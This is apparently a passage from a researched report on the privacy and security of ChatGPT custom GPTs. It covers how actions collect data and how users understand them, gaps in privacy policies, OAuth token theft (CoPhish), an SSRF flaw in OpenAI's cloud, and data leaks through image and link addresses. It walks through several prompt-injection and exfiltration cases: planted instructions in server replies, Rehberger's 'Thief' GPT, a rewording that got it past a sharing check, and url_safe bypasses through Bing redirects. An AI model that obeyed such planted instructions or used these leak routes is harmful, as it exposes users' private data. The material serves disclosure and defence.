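Ma and colleagues interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024, for an average of 69 minutes each. Nine were professional creators who had built GPTs for the public, eight had some experience building custom assistants, and six had only used them. The researchers asked about three kinds of GPT: one with only built-in features, one with actions, and one that required users to log in to another service. They asked participants where they thought the data went, then compared the answers with OpenAI's documents.

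Seven participants thought that the builder of a basic GPT could collect their conversations. People who had built GPTs knew from experience that they couldn't see users' conversations. One of them wished he could see them so that he could improve his chatbot.

Twelve participants understood that builders or outside services could collect data through actions, but most participants were unsure what data they collected. One researcher, who had built two GPTs, assumed that a GPT for finding academic papers would send only an article's title and summary, "even if I accidentally put my name" in the chat. He would be right if the action's schema had fields only for a title and a summary, but the GPT could also send his name if the schema included a free-text field. Others assumed that outside services collected everything, including email addresses and login details.

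Five participants watched what actions GPTs requested and preferred to approve each one separately. One of them closed a GPT when it responded to a simple request by immediately trying to contact an outside website. But he was also one of seven participants who described accepting privacy risks in return for useful features, often without reading the privacy documents. People may be careful about an odd request from a stranger's GPT and much less careful about one that seems to fit the task, as the health assistant's "reason" field would.

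The sample was small, and it probably overstates how well people understand actions. The researchers accepted only people who passed a basic knowledge test about GPTs, and most participants had built one. If they were unsure what an action sends, a patient who has just found the health assistant is unlikely to know more. But the researchers asked people to describe their experiences and beliefs, so the study doesn't measure how often users approve a request they would have refused if they had understood it.

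Some builders were not well prepared to handle privacy either. One creator learned he needed a privacy policy only when he built a GPT with an action, and he had ChatGPT write it. Another copied a standard policy from a tool he used to earn money from his GPTs. Some users expected builders to protect their privacy, while several builders thought this was OpenAI's job.

Ma and colleagues recommend that ChatGPT tell users what an action will collect before it runs, and show the action's status during and after the request. They also suggest it show how long a connection lasts and whether the user is still logged in, since participants were often confused about this. For the health assistant, the most useful notice would probably show the exact text of every field and let the patient delete the mention of chest pains before sending the booking.

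### What can come back from the server

The booking service's reply becomes part of the conversation, so it can contain a prompt injection. OpenAI recommends that servers return raw data, such as a list of appointments, and let the model write the answer. This makes replies easier for the model to use, but it doesn't make them safe, because raw data can include text that contains an injection.

For example, the booking service might let clinics write their own profiles. A dishonest clinic could hide an instruction in its profile for the model to copy the entire lab report into the reason for the booking. The booking service would return the profile along with the available times, and if the model followed the instruction, the clinic would receive the report with the appointment. The booking service would have done nothing malicious, though it should have checked the profiles.

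A dishonest booking service could put a similar instruction in its own reply. The first request might contain only a postcode and a date, which the patient would readily approve. The service could then reply that the booking needs more information and instruct the model to send another request. An approval prompt might stop this if the patient reads the new text. But a prompt may not appear if the patient has already clicked "always allow" and the second operation is not marked as consequential.

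Servers can also return up to ten files at a time, each up to 10 MB, but not images or videos. OpenAI treats these much like files the user uploaded. The model may search them, open them in the code environment or send them in later requests to actions. A planted instruction could therefore arrive in a document as well as in the reply itself.

The other risk comes from combining several actions in one assistant. Suppose the builder of the health assistant adds a second action that compares prices at pharmacies. Wu and colleagues point out that ChatGPT processes all of a GPT's action descriptions in the same context window. The model can also use the whole conversation when it fills in the fields for either action.

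The model can pass data between the two servers even if they have no connection with each other. If the booking service returns an appointment at an HIV clinic and the patient then asks about the price of a prescription, the model might mention the clinic in its request to the pharmacy service. It could do this simply because the pharmacy's schema has a field for "other relevant information". The model can also take a document that one action returned and include it in a later request to another.

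A malicious action could deliberately seek information from outside its own exchanges with the user, and Wu and colleagues warn that prompt injection could give it access. They add that OpenAI had no "foolproof access control mechanisms" and left developers to define how GPTs ask for permission. Their study mainly examined what data actions collect, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Still, it is safest to keep two actions in separate assistants if one handles medical data that the other doesn't need.

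In company workspaces, administrators can limit actions to approved domains, but this doesn't stop two approved services from receiving each other's data.

### Authentication and who holds the credentials

Authentication lets a server check who is making a request. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* describes three options, and builders can choose different ones for different actions.

| Option | What the server can recognise | Who holds the credential |
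|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | No particular builder or user account | There is no credential |
| API key | The builder's access | The builder, with an encrypted copy at OpenAI |
| OAuth | The user's own account | OpenAI holds a token for the account and sends it to the server, while the user keeps the password |

An API key is a secret code that works like a password for software. The builder enters it once, and ChatGPT uses it for everyone who talks to the GPT. In *How to handle user API keys in custom actions*, a forum member confirms that builders can store only their own key this way, not a separate key for each user. The key therefore identifies the builder to the booking service but doesn't identify the patient.

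OAuth is a standard that lets someone give a program access to an account without sharing the password. When the patient first asks for something that needs an account, ChatGPT shows a button to sign in to the service's domain. After the patient signs in and grants permissions, the service issues an access token, a temporary code that ChatGPT can use in place of the password. ChatGPT includes the token with every request to the action.

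The builder also enters a client ID and a client secret, which identify the application to the service. Users can see the client ID, while OpenAI stores the secret in encrypted form.

Three of Ma's participants worried that builders or outside companies could get their passwords. OAuth should prevent this, as long as the sign-in page is genuine. However, the server receives a token, and anyone who steals it may be able to use whatever permissions the patient granted. A stolen token is much more dangerous if it allows reading all the patient's email than if it covers only appointments.

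The connection can also last longer than the conversation. The service may issue a refresh token, which ChatGPT uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. One participant hoped that GPTs would log out automatically after use, but it is safer for users to check the accounts they have connected through OAuth, which OpenAI lets them review and manage.

OpenAI requires all sign-in domains to match the domain of the action's main endpoints, with exceptions for the sign-in services of Google, Microsoft and Adobe. For other services, the rule makes it harder for a builder to send the user to one company's sign-in page and the token to another company's server. The exceptions are useful because many websites accept these accounts, but they also make the user rely more on the permissions screen.

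None of these authentication options limits what the model puts in the fields. Authentication can keep strangers out of the booking service's systems, but the service still receives whatever the assistant sends. OAuth may reduce the patient's privacy in one respect, because signing in connects the request to a lasting account, and the 24-hour identifier then no longer offers much anonymity.

### The flaw that reached OpenAI's cloud

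In 2025, Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, was building a custom GPT when he found that the configuration of an action could also endanger OpenAI's own systems, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. OpenAI did not properly check the web addresses that builders entered for actions. Because OpenAI's servers made the requests, a builder could reach an address inside the company's cloud that outsiders couldn't reach directly.

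Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. Krut used it to contact the Azure Instance Metadata Service, which gives programs running in Microsoft's cloud their settings and temporary credentials. His first attempt failed because OpenAI accepted only encrypted web addresses and the service didn't use encryption. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, explains that Krut got around this with a redirect, then used the action's authentication settings to meet another of the service's requirements.

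The service returned a valid token for managing resources in Azure. Krut could have used it to access the cloud infrastructure beneath ChatGPT. He reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding security problems. OpenAI rated it high severity and quickly fixed it.

Neither SecurityWeek nor Underhill reports that anyone stole user data this way. The builder could send the request with a test button in the GPT editor, so the attack didn't need a user, and an approval prompt for users wouldn't have stopped it. The patient can decide whether to trust the booking service, but has to rely on OpenAI to keep builders out of its internal systems.

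### CoPhish and stolen sign-in tokens

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how an assistant's sign-in process can give an attacker access to a user's account. The researchers used Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service for building custom chatbots called agents. An agent can have a demo page on a real Microsoft domain, much as the fake GPT Huntress found ran on the real ChatGPT site.

In Datadog's demonstration, the attacker creates an agent that looks like an official Microsoft assistant and sends its link to the victim. The agent asks the victim to log in, and the login button opens a request to give permissions to an application the attacker controls. If the victim accepts, Microsoft's sign-in service provides a code to enter into the chat, which is a normal part of the process.

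The agent then receives an access token for the victim's account, and a step that the attacker added earlier to the agent's sign-in workflow sends the token to an outside server. The victim gets no warning that it was sent and can keep chatting with the agent as usual. The victim's network traffic won't show a connection to the attacker's server either, because Microsoft's servers send the token.

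The attacker builds the theft into the workflow, so it happens whenever someone completes the login. This attack doesn't rely on prompt injection or on a model sharing too much. Strong passwords don't help, because the attacker never needs the password.

Microsoft limits which permissions different people can grant. At the time of Datadog's report, an attacker who already had access to an account in an organisation could target its ordinary employees, who could give an internal application access to their email, chats, calendars and OneNote notes. Since July 2025, Microsoft had required an administrator's consent before these employees could grant access to files and sites in SharePoint and OneDrive.

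Administrators who manage applications were at greater risk. They could grant an application any permission to act for a user, even if the application came from outside the organisation. An attacker could therefore target them without first breaking in.

Datadog published the report on 20 October 2025. Microsoft had already announced a change for later that month that would stop ordinary employees from granting most of the remaining permissions, apart from access to OneNote. Datadog warned that this change would not protect administrators, since the rules for ordinary users don't apply to them. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* reports that Microsoft also confirmed plans to address the technique. The article calls CoPhish a campaign, but Datadog's report describes a demonstration by researchers and doesn't identify any victims.

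Datadog tested Copilot Studio, not custom GPTs, so its results don't show that the same attack works in ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule about matching domains may block some versions of the attack. But both systems let a builder connect an assistant to a user's account, and users of either may trust the assistant because it appears on a familiar company's website.

Datadog recommends that organisations set stricter rules on which permissions employees can grant, and stop ordinary employees from registering new applications. It also suggests monitoring for unusual consents, new agents and changes to an agent's sign-in workflow. That monitoring depends on Microsoft's logs, which may be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs found in a follow-up post that Copilot Studio was not consistently recording two of the four event types the lab had earlier reported as missing.

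## Measurements of what actions collect

Outsiders cannot see the requests that custom GPTs send, but in 2024 they could download the schemas of public GPTs. Three research teams used these schemas to estimate what data actions collect, and two of them compared the results with the builders' privacy policies. All three studied the GPT Store as it was in 2024, before OpenAI closed it to most new builders.

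### How to measure collection from outside

OpenAI doesn't publish a complete list of GPTs, so researchers have to find them. Wu and colleagues collected links from 13 sources, mostly independent websites that catalogue GPTs. They took each GPT's identifier from its link and used it to download the configuration from OpenAI's servers. When a GPT has actions, the configuration includes their schemas and links to their privacy policies.

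The researchers then sort the fields by the kind of data they ask for. Builders describe the same thing in many different words and languages. A field for a location might ask for a city and state or, in French, for the name of a municipality. The researchers label a sample of descriptions by hand, then have a language model or a smaller classifier label the rest. Finally, they search each privacy policy for a sentence that covers each kind of data. For the health assistant's booking action, the results might look like this:

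| Field | Kind of data | Wording in the privacy policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| postcode | Location | "We collect your postcode" | Clear |
| date | Time | "We collect booking details" | Vague |
| reason | Health or conversation text | Nothing relevant | Omitted |

Wu and colleagues also labeled policies "ambiguous" if they contained contradictory statements, and "incorrect" if they stated that something was not collected when the action requests it.

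This method lets researchers compare thousands of actions without running any of them. But a schema shows only what an action can request, not what the model puts in each field or what the server does with the data.

Some actions also pass requests on. Wu and colleagues found two that could load other actions while running. One, from Zapier, a company that links online services, gave access to thousands more. A crawl of schemas can't show which of these actions receive the user's data.

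Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, tested what the model actually puts in the fields. They rebuilt three actions from their dataset on their own servers, typed prompts into GPTs connected to them, and recorded what arrived. A weather action received the location exactly as the user had typed it, with nothing added from the user's internet address. An action for building CVs had many fields, and the model tried to fill all of them with information from the prompt.

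The remaining action had a field for the user's original text. Its description told the model to mask sensitive details such as names, but the server received the full prompt unmasked. When the schema had no such field, the server received no conversation text.

These tests suggest that schemas are a fairly good guide to what data leaves ChatGPT, though three actions tested by hand are too few to show how often the model sends more or less than the schema implies. Carrillo and colleagues also found nothing linking one session to another, but their servers seem to have displayed only the fields, so they may have missed the identifiers that developers have reported in request headers.

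### The three samples

Carrillo and colleagues crawled an independent GPT catalogue in April 2024 and added an existing dataset called BeeTrove. Wu and colleagues crawled their 13 sources in May. Wei and Xue drew their sample from a list they compiled in June and ran their tests between July and October. They captured the schemas from browser traffic while using the GPTs.

| | Carrillo and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wei and Xue |
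|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs in the sample | 343,122 | 119,274 | 10,000 |
| GPTs with actions | 8,192 (2.4%) | 4.6% | 1,568 (15.7%) |
| Material analysed | 44,102 fields in 5,286 GPTs | 4,592 actions | 1,568 schemas |
| Tool for labelling data | RoBERTa, a small language model | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
| Quality of the labels | 87% (macro F1) | About 92% accurate | No overall figure |

The share of GPTs with actions probably varies so much between studies because some samples contained more popular GPTs than others. Wei and Xue drew theirs from three bands of popularity, including one for GPTs with more than 1,000 conversations. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers only the 500 most popular GPTs, of which 91 (18%) used outside services. Someone who uses a popular GPT is therefore more likely to encounter an action than the figures for the whole store suggest.

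Wu and colleagues started with Google's list of data types for Android apps and adapted it by reading 1,000 descriptions. At first, more than a third of all the descriptions in their data didn't fit any type. They expanded the list to 145 types in 24 categories, which left about 8% unclassified. Their classifier picked the right category for 92.83% of 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions and the right type for 91.53%. Many of the errors involved descriptions that were empty or covered several kinds of data.

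Carrillo and colleagues built their list of 83 categories from American and European definitions of personal data. They trained their classifier on 775 fields they had labelled with some help from GPT-4o. Its 87% is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored 61% on the same task. This doesn't mean Wu's classifier, which also used GPT-4o, was inaccurate, because the two teams used different categories and prompts.

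### What actions ask for

About half of the actions in Wu's sample (49.84%) collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Third-party actions, which run on a different domain from the builder's, collected only 6.03% more on average than builders' own actions. It probably matters more that 82.9% of actions were third-party, so the data usually went to a company other than the builder.

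Carrillo and colleagues found that 15,392 of the fields in their sample, or about 35%, could carry personal or sensitive data. Two-thirds of these held conversation text, web addresses or language settings. A web address can be revealing if it leads to someone's profile, but many are harmless, and a language setting rarely reveals much. Without web addresses and language settings, the share falls to about 23%.

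The two studies' results look far apart because Carrillo's main figure counts fields, while many of Wu's figures count GPTs. A GPT might have one field for the user's question and nine for settings, so question fields would be 10% of its total even though every user's question could be sent out through that field. Carrillo and colleagues also report their policy results by GPT, which allows a rough comparison.

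| Kind of data | Wu and colleagues: share of GPTs with actions | Carrillo and colleagues: share of GPTs | Carrillo and colleagues: share of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries or conversation text | 46.5% | 35–48% | 11.5% |
| Web addresses | 25.6% | About 36% | 5.8% |
| Passwords and other credentials | 9.1% | About 9% | 1.8% |
| Email addresses | 6.5% | About 8% | 1.5% |
| Medical records or history | 0.1% | About 0.4% | 0.2% |

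The first row shows a range because Carrillo's paper gives a count of 1,831 GPTs that captured conversations, but its breakdown adds up to 2,437. Wei and Xue found that 738 GPTs, or 47% of those with actions in their study, collected users' queries, which is close to Wu's figure. Nearly half of GPTs with actions probably had a field that could carry the user's own words.

Such a field isn't necessarily a problem, since a search service needs a query, and sending "leeks and potatoes" to a recipe GPT reveals little about the user.

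Carrillo and colleagues also added up the conversations people had with GPTs that had each kind of field. GPTs with fields for CVs had 972,649 conversations, those with fields for email addresses had 346,540, and those with fields for medical history had 8,258. These totals include conversations in which the user never triggered the action, so they show only how many conversations could have leaked such data.

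### Prohibited and unnecessary data

*OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes a January 2024 OpenAI policy that barred builders from asking users for sensitive identifiers. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that 9.1% of GPTs with actions had an action that collected security credentials. Only 4.6% of the GPTs they crawled had actions, so this is about 0.4% of their sample.

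API keys were the most common of these credentials, appearing in 6.1% of GPTs with actions, followed by access tokens at 2.2% and passwords at 0.7%. Carrillo's "password" category covers about 9% of GPTs, so it probably includes keys and tokens too.

Wu and colleagues also tried some of the GPTs. One called Cax TaskPal asked for the user's name and password for a calendar service, saying it needed them for OAuth, although OAuth doesn't involve giving the GPT a password. Another GPT, which offered to look for signs of pneumonia, asked users to upload chest X-rays and sent them to an outside server. The researchers could not open the privacy policy for that action.

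Wei and Xue looked for GPTs that collected data they did not need. They had a language model compare each GPT's instructions with its schemas, and it flagged 18 of the 1,293 GPTs it analysed. They then checked the 18 by using them and confirmed unnecessary collection in eight. Four others were false alarms, four had servers that no longer responded, and one required an account. These counts leave one of the 18 unexplained.

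Six of the eight actions collected email addresses, and the address was optional in three of them. One action collected an email address so that the service could follow up later. Another prompted users to choose a password for an online CV, although the server generated its own. Some people might reuse a password from another account.

Over-collection may be more common than the 0.6% found (eight out of 1,293), because the researchers checked only the GPTs that the model had flagged and don't know how many it missed. The method also relies on the builder's instructions to establish what the GPT needs, so a builder can make almost any question look necessary by writing a task that requires it. A free-text field passes the test if the GPT needs the user's question, no matter what else the user includes in it.

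Some of the eight are also debatable. For example, Wei and Xue considered a company name unnecessary for writing a LinkedIn connection request, but many people would want to mention where they work.

### Advertising, tracking and shared conversations

Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI had lifted its restrictions on advertising in custom GPTs. The most common advertising action they found, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.50% of GPTs with actions, or roughly 190 GPTs (0.16% of the whole sample). AdIntelli collected the GPT's name and description, along with keywords from the conversation, which it could use to choose relevant ads.

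An advertising action can receive more information about a user than the action that performs the requested task. Wu and colleagues tried a GPT called Healthy Chef, which suggested recipes and included an advertising action called Adzedek. The recipe action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the entire query, including health information. If the health assistant had a similar action, an advertiser could learn about the patient's cholesterol while the booking service received only a postcode and a date.

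Wu and colleagues call this indirect exposure, and it requires a GPT to have more than one action. In both Wu's and Carrillo's studies, about nine in ten GPTs with actions had only one. Among those with more than one, 55.3% in Wu's sample and 72.3% in Carrillo's connected to different domains, which made such exposure possible. Wu's examples show that it did happen, but neither team measured how often.

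Some GPTs combine actions in ways that suggest an interest in tracking users. An action called "Analytics to improve this assistant" collected search queries and appeared in 0.54% of GPTs with actions. Three GPTs had both this action and AdIntelli, an advertising action. Websites often combine advertising and analytics services to target ads, and Wu and colleagues think custom GPTs may have been moving toward the same practice.

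The researchers also warn that an action used in many GPTs could link a person's activity across them. AdIntelli was well placed to do this, though they didn't observe it. It would need a way to recognise the person, such as an email address in a field.

Ads also appear on servers that use MCP, the standard through which apps offer tools and data to a model. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 open MCP endpoints examined in November 2026, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and nearly two-thirds of the links in the ads hid their destinations. Even when an ad is labeled, the model may leave the label out of its answer.

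AdIntelli's 3.50% is a share of GPTs with actions, while the newer figure is a share of all open endpoints and excludes servers that require a login, so the difference doesn't mean that advertising has declined since 2024. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the ads that servers returned, not the data the servers kept. But many servers changed their ads when the researchers changed the topic or showed an intention to buy something, so those servers were evidently using the query to choose the ads.

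### The privacy-policy rule

OpenAI requires a valid privacy policy link for each action in a public GPT, whether the GPT is listed in the store or shared by link. The GPT as a whole doesn't need a policy. If the health assistant had a booking action and a pharmacy action, a careful patient would have to read both policies.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) are stricter. Developers must show users a legally adequate privacy notice before processing their personal data, and may not collect more than they reasonably need for the purposes they disclose. They may use a request from ChatGPT only to respond to it, follow its instructions or comply with the law. The terms also ban payment card data and health information protected by HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. But OpenAI does not commit to monitoring compliance. The current version dates from December 2025, so the 2024 studies don't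 show how well developers follow it.

Most builders provided a working link to a privacy policy. Wu and colleagues downloaded policies for 93.96% of actions. Yan and colleagues found working links for 92 of the 109 outside domains used by the most popular GPTs. Most of the other links were broken or led only to the service's homepage, and one was a placeholder that the builder had never replaced. Yan's team got the links from a "Privacy settings" window in each GPT's menu, where users could also see which domains the GPT contacted.

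A working link didn't always lead to a useful policy. About 39% of the policies in Wu's sample appeared more than once. Among those that appeared at least four times, a third came from outside services such as Google or GitHub, 27% were empty, and about 5% were OpenAI's own policy. Carrillo and colleagues found hundreds of policies from automatic generators and 142 links to a Canadian government website.

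Wu and colleagues found that only 5.8% of actions had a privacy policy consistent with all the data they collected. Carrillo and colleagues instead sorted GPTs into three groups.

| Result | Meaning | Share of GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The policy explicitly mentions every kind of personal data sent | 15% |
| Partial | The policy mentions only some of it, or is vague | 42.7% |
| Broken | The policy is missing, unusable or mentions none of it | 37.9% |

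The remaining 4.4% had policies in languages other than English, which the team's software could not analyse.

The difference between 5.8% and 15% comes largely from what each team expected a policy to cover. Wu and colleagues checked every kind of data, including harmless settings, while Carrillo and colleagues checked only personal data. But Wu's team accepted vague statements, and Carrillo's did not. In Wu's study, one action that collected 20 items passed with a policy that mentioned all of them only vaguely. Wu's figure is also a share of actions, while Carrillo's is a share of GPTs.

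Carrillo's 15% figure overstates disclosure. Of the 792 GPTs in the "complete" group, 753 sent no personal data, so they had nothing to disclose. Only 39 sent personal data and disclosed all of it. At least 3,879 GPTs in the study had a field for personal data, so those 39 are only about 1% of them.

Wu's 5.8%, in contrast, is probably too low. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about 13% of the items their software had marked as inconsistent were actually disclosed. One such mistake is enough to fail an action whose policy discloses everything it collects. Nearly half of the actions had policies that covered more than half of the data they collected, so many builders had made some effort to disclose.

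Carrillo and colleagues found that the share of GPTs with broken disclosure was about 41 percentage points higher among those that handled financial data than among the rest, and about 30 points higher among those that handled employment data. Users might want disclosure most for these kinds of data. They found no clear pattern for health data, perhaps because so few GPTs collected it.

The page that the rule gave most users did not reliably describe what data an action would collect. A patient could learn more from the fields in the approval prompt, when one appears. Carrillo and colleagues recommend that ChatGPT let users edit these fields before sending them, and that OpenAI check builders' privacy policies against their schemas. OpenAI could run that check with much the same software the researchers used.

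### Careless collection and theft

Many of the problems these studies found look like carelessness. Almost 2% of GPTs with actions included "OpenAI Profile", a sample action that OpenAI had once supplied in the GPT editor. Others still had a sample action for the weather or a pet shop. Wu and colleagues suspect that many builders added these samples by accident. The builder who asked the model to mask users' names was apparently trying to protect the users, but would have received their names anyway.

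Careless data collection can still do serious harm. Users may not know that a server holds their passwords or medical details, especially if the privacy policy was copied from Google's.

The evidence for deliberate theft is much weaker. None of the three studies traced a user's data to a thief or an unauthorised buyer, and their methods could not have done so. Carrillo and colleagues explicitly excluded what servers store and how they later use it. Cax TaskPal's request for a password is the most suspicious case, but it could have come from either a criminal or a beginner who misunderstood OAuth.

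A data thief also has little reason to write an unusual schema. Wei and Xue's test would probably classify the health assistant's "reason" field as necessary for booking an appointment, and a well-written privacy policy could fully disclose it. In that case, all three studies would give the thief's assistant the same result as an honest clinic's.

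## Leaks through images and links

A data thief may not need an action. If ChatGPT displays images from other websites, a custom GPT can send data out in the images' web addresses, and a study of action schemas would miss these leaks. Researchers reported this flaw to OpenAI months before custom GPTs existed. OpenAI has since made it much harder to exploit but has not completely fixed it.

### How an address carries data

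ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes the image's web address, and the chat window fetches the image. *Bing Chat*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, explains that the browser connects to this address without the user doing anything.

The image's server receives the whole address, including any text at the end. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. The builder of the health assistant could therefore tell the model to add an image to each answer and put the patient's name and HIV result at the end of the image's address. The image could be a single transparent pixel. The name and result would be in the server's log by the time the image loaded.

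No approval prompt appears, because ChatGPT hasn't called an action. The builder doesn't need a privacy policy for the server either. When the patient's own browser loads the image, the server also receives the network address of the patient's device, which an action would have hidden.

Links can carry data in the same way, but only once something opens them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives an example in which ChatGPT has information that a user lives in London. When the user asks where to buy a car nearby, ChatGPT offers a link to a car search with "London" in the URL. Clicking the link tells the site where the user lives. Most people would be happy to share their city, but a URL could just as easily include a medical diagnosis.

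A link can leak data even if the user doesn't click it. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram visit links to build previews of them. PromptArmor, a security company, warned in February 2026 that these previews could leak data from AI agents that people talk to through the apps. Agents that browse the web also open links themselves.

### The discovery of the image flaw

SecurityWeek credits Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, with discovering the image flaw independently in the spring of 2023. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack in which a malicious web page secretly adds an instruction to any text a visitor copies. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT without checking it, the model attaches an invisible image to its answer and puts part of the conversation in the image's address. The instruction can also require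 an image in every later answer, so the visitor's next messages leak too.

The attack didn't always work, because ChatGPT's answers varied and sometimes didn't follow the instruction. Samoilenko found it fairly easy to extract the user's messages or code, but very difficult to extract passwords or API keys.

OpenAI first responded that displaying images was a feature and that it didn't plan to address the problem, according to SecurityWeek. Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed in May 2023 with a browser rule that generally blocked outside images from loading, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

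### The "Thief" GPT

Custom GPTs made the flaw easier to exploit because a builder could put the request for an image in the GPT's instructions instead of tricking someone into pasting text. Rehberger built a GPT to demonstrate this in November 2023 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*.

Rehberger's GPT, named "Thief", offered to play tic-tac-toe. Before the game, it asked for the user's email address, supposedly to personalise the experience, and for a password as part of a "security process". It then added the answers to the address of a hidden image, and his server received them.

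Many people would probably have refused to give a password to play tic-tac-toe, but the health assistant's questions are more plausible, and a hidden image could send out the answers just as easily.

Rehberger also tried to share the GPT with other people. New GPTs were private by default, and ChatGPT refused to let him share this one because it failed the "brand and usage" guidelines. The first version contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", and the GPT passed after he reworded it. He then restricted it to people with the link so that it wouldn't appear in the GPT Store. He suspected that a language model was doing the check, in which case even a trivial change of wording might sometimes alter the result.

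He reported the GPT to OpenAI on 13 November 2023, a week after the launch of custom GPTs. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer his two follow-up messages. He published his findings on 12 December. The theft still worked later that month, when he demonstrated it live on a consenting victim. The next day, he noticed that OpenAI had started checking the addresses of images.

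### Checking addresses before loading them

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the new check, a feature called url_safe. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to OpenAI's servers, which labeled it safe or unsafe. If the label was unsafe, the browser never contacted the image's server. Willison found this approach "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

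At first the check protected only the website, and the iPhone app kept loading images without it. The check also let some data through on the website. Rehberger set up 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. He used two of these to send the word "hi" to his server. He could not work out why url_safe accepted the address for "a" but rejected the one for "d".

If such a check relies on a list of trusted domains, an attacker can still receive data through one of them. Rehberger found that url_safe trusted windows.net, a domain on which Microsoft rents out storage. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, anyone could open a storage account there, have ChatGPT load an image from it, and read the data in the account's logs. He reported this and other gaps in October 2024, and some were still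 open when he wrote about them in 2025.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Willison describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program that allowed images from the Google Docs domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can save text contained in a web address, so an attacker could collect a victim's emails in a form. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought it and received customer data in their logs.

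Many reputable sites have redirect addresses that immediately forward the visitor somewhere else, so a check that looks only at the starting domain can approve a request that ends up on an attacker's server.

### Information in the choice of address

Even if a check solves all of these problems and allows only a few fixed addresses that nobody can alter, ChatGPT can still reveal some information through its choice of address.

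If an attacker owns 32 web pages and has assigned a meaning to each, a visit to one of them conveys 5 bits, enough to answer five yes-or-no questions, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. In general, a choice among *n* addresses conveys up to log₂ *n* bits, and *k* such choices convey up to *k* times as much.

| Fixed addresses | Bits per visit | What one visit could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Whether an HIV test was positive |
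| 32 | 5 | One letter of a name |
| 1,024 | 10 | One word from a list of 1,024 |

A century has about 36,500 possible dates of birth. Four visits to a set of 32 addresses allow 32⁴, or 1,048,576, different sequences, which is more than enough to identify the patient's date of birth. A reviewer who opened all 32 pages would find no private data on them or in their addresses, because the order of the visits encodes the data.

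This method has practical limits. Rehberger notes that requests can arrive in the wrong order, and that browsers keep copies of images they have already loaded. To spell "hello", for example, the browser might load the picture for "l" only once. An attacker could probably get around both problems by making a separate address for each letter in each position, but this would require many more addresses.

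### Tenable's HackedGPT findings

On 5 November 2025, the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. It includes an attack on url_safe that combined redirects with fixed addresses.

The researchers worked out that url_safe's result depended on how trusted the domain and subdomain were, any extra data in the address, and the context of the conversation. But addresses on bing.com always passed. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the visitor to the listed site, so any page that Bing listed had an address that url_safe would accept.

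An attacker couldn't alter these Bing links to add a patient's name, so the researchers had Bing list a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then send out a word by loading the links for the word's letters in order.

To show how an outsider might use this, the researchers planted instructions in a blog comment. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the post, a separate model called SearchGPT read the page. SearchGPT had no access to the user's conversation or saved memories, so the comment couldn't make it reveal much. But its summary went into the conversation for ChatGPT to read, so the comment made SearchGPT end the summary with new instructions, which a display bug hid from the user. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT followed these instructions as if they were part of its own earlier answer and leaked private information through images.

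This attack targeted ordinary ChatGPT, not a custom GPT. The same comment could probably have worked on a custom GPT with web search, which would have put the patient's lab report at risk. Tenable's attacks on saved memory would not have worked on one, because custom GPTs don't use saved memory.

Tenable's advisories show that some fixes came slowly. The table draws on Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* and *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (all 2025).

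| Flaw | Full report to OpenAI | Status in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| url_safe accepted Bing's redirecting links | 10 December 2024 | Unresolved |
| A web page could plant false saved memories | 30 December 2024 | Unresolved |
| A link to ChatGPT could submit a prompt automatically | 15 April 2025 | Changes announced on 11 July 2025 |

OpenAI had released to all users an earlier fix for the automatic prompts by 30 April, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. The July changes also improved the address check. Tenable wrote in its November report that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but that several still worked in ChatGPT 5. It showed the blog-comment attack succeeding on that version, which suggests the July improvements had not fully blocked the Bing route. Rehberger says further changes, made in about August 2025, stopped the attacks he had demonstrated.

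### OpenAI's test for public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI explained that it now decides whether an address is safe by checking whether that exact address was already public before ChatGPT tried to open it. The company had rejected lists of trusted sites, partly because trusted sites can redirect to other sites and partly because strict lists produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

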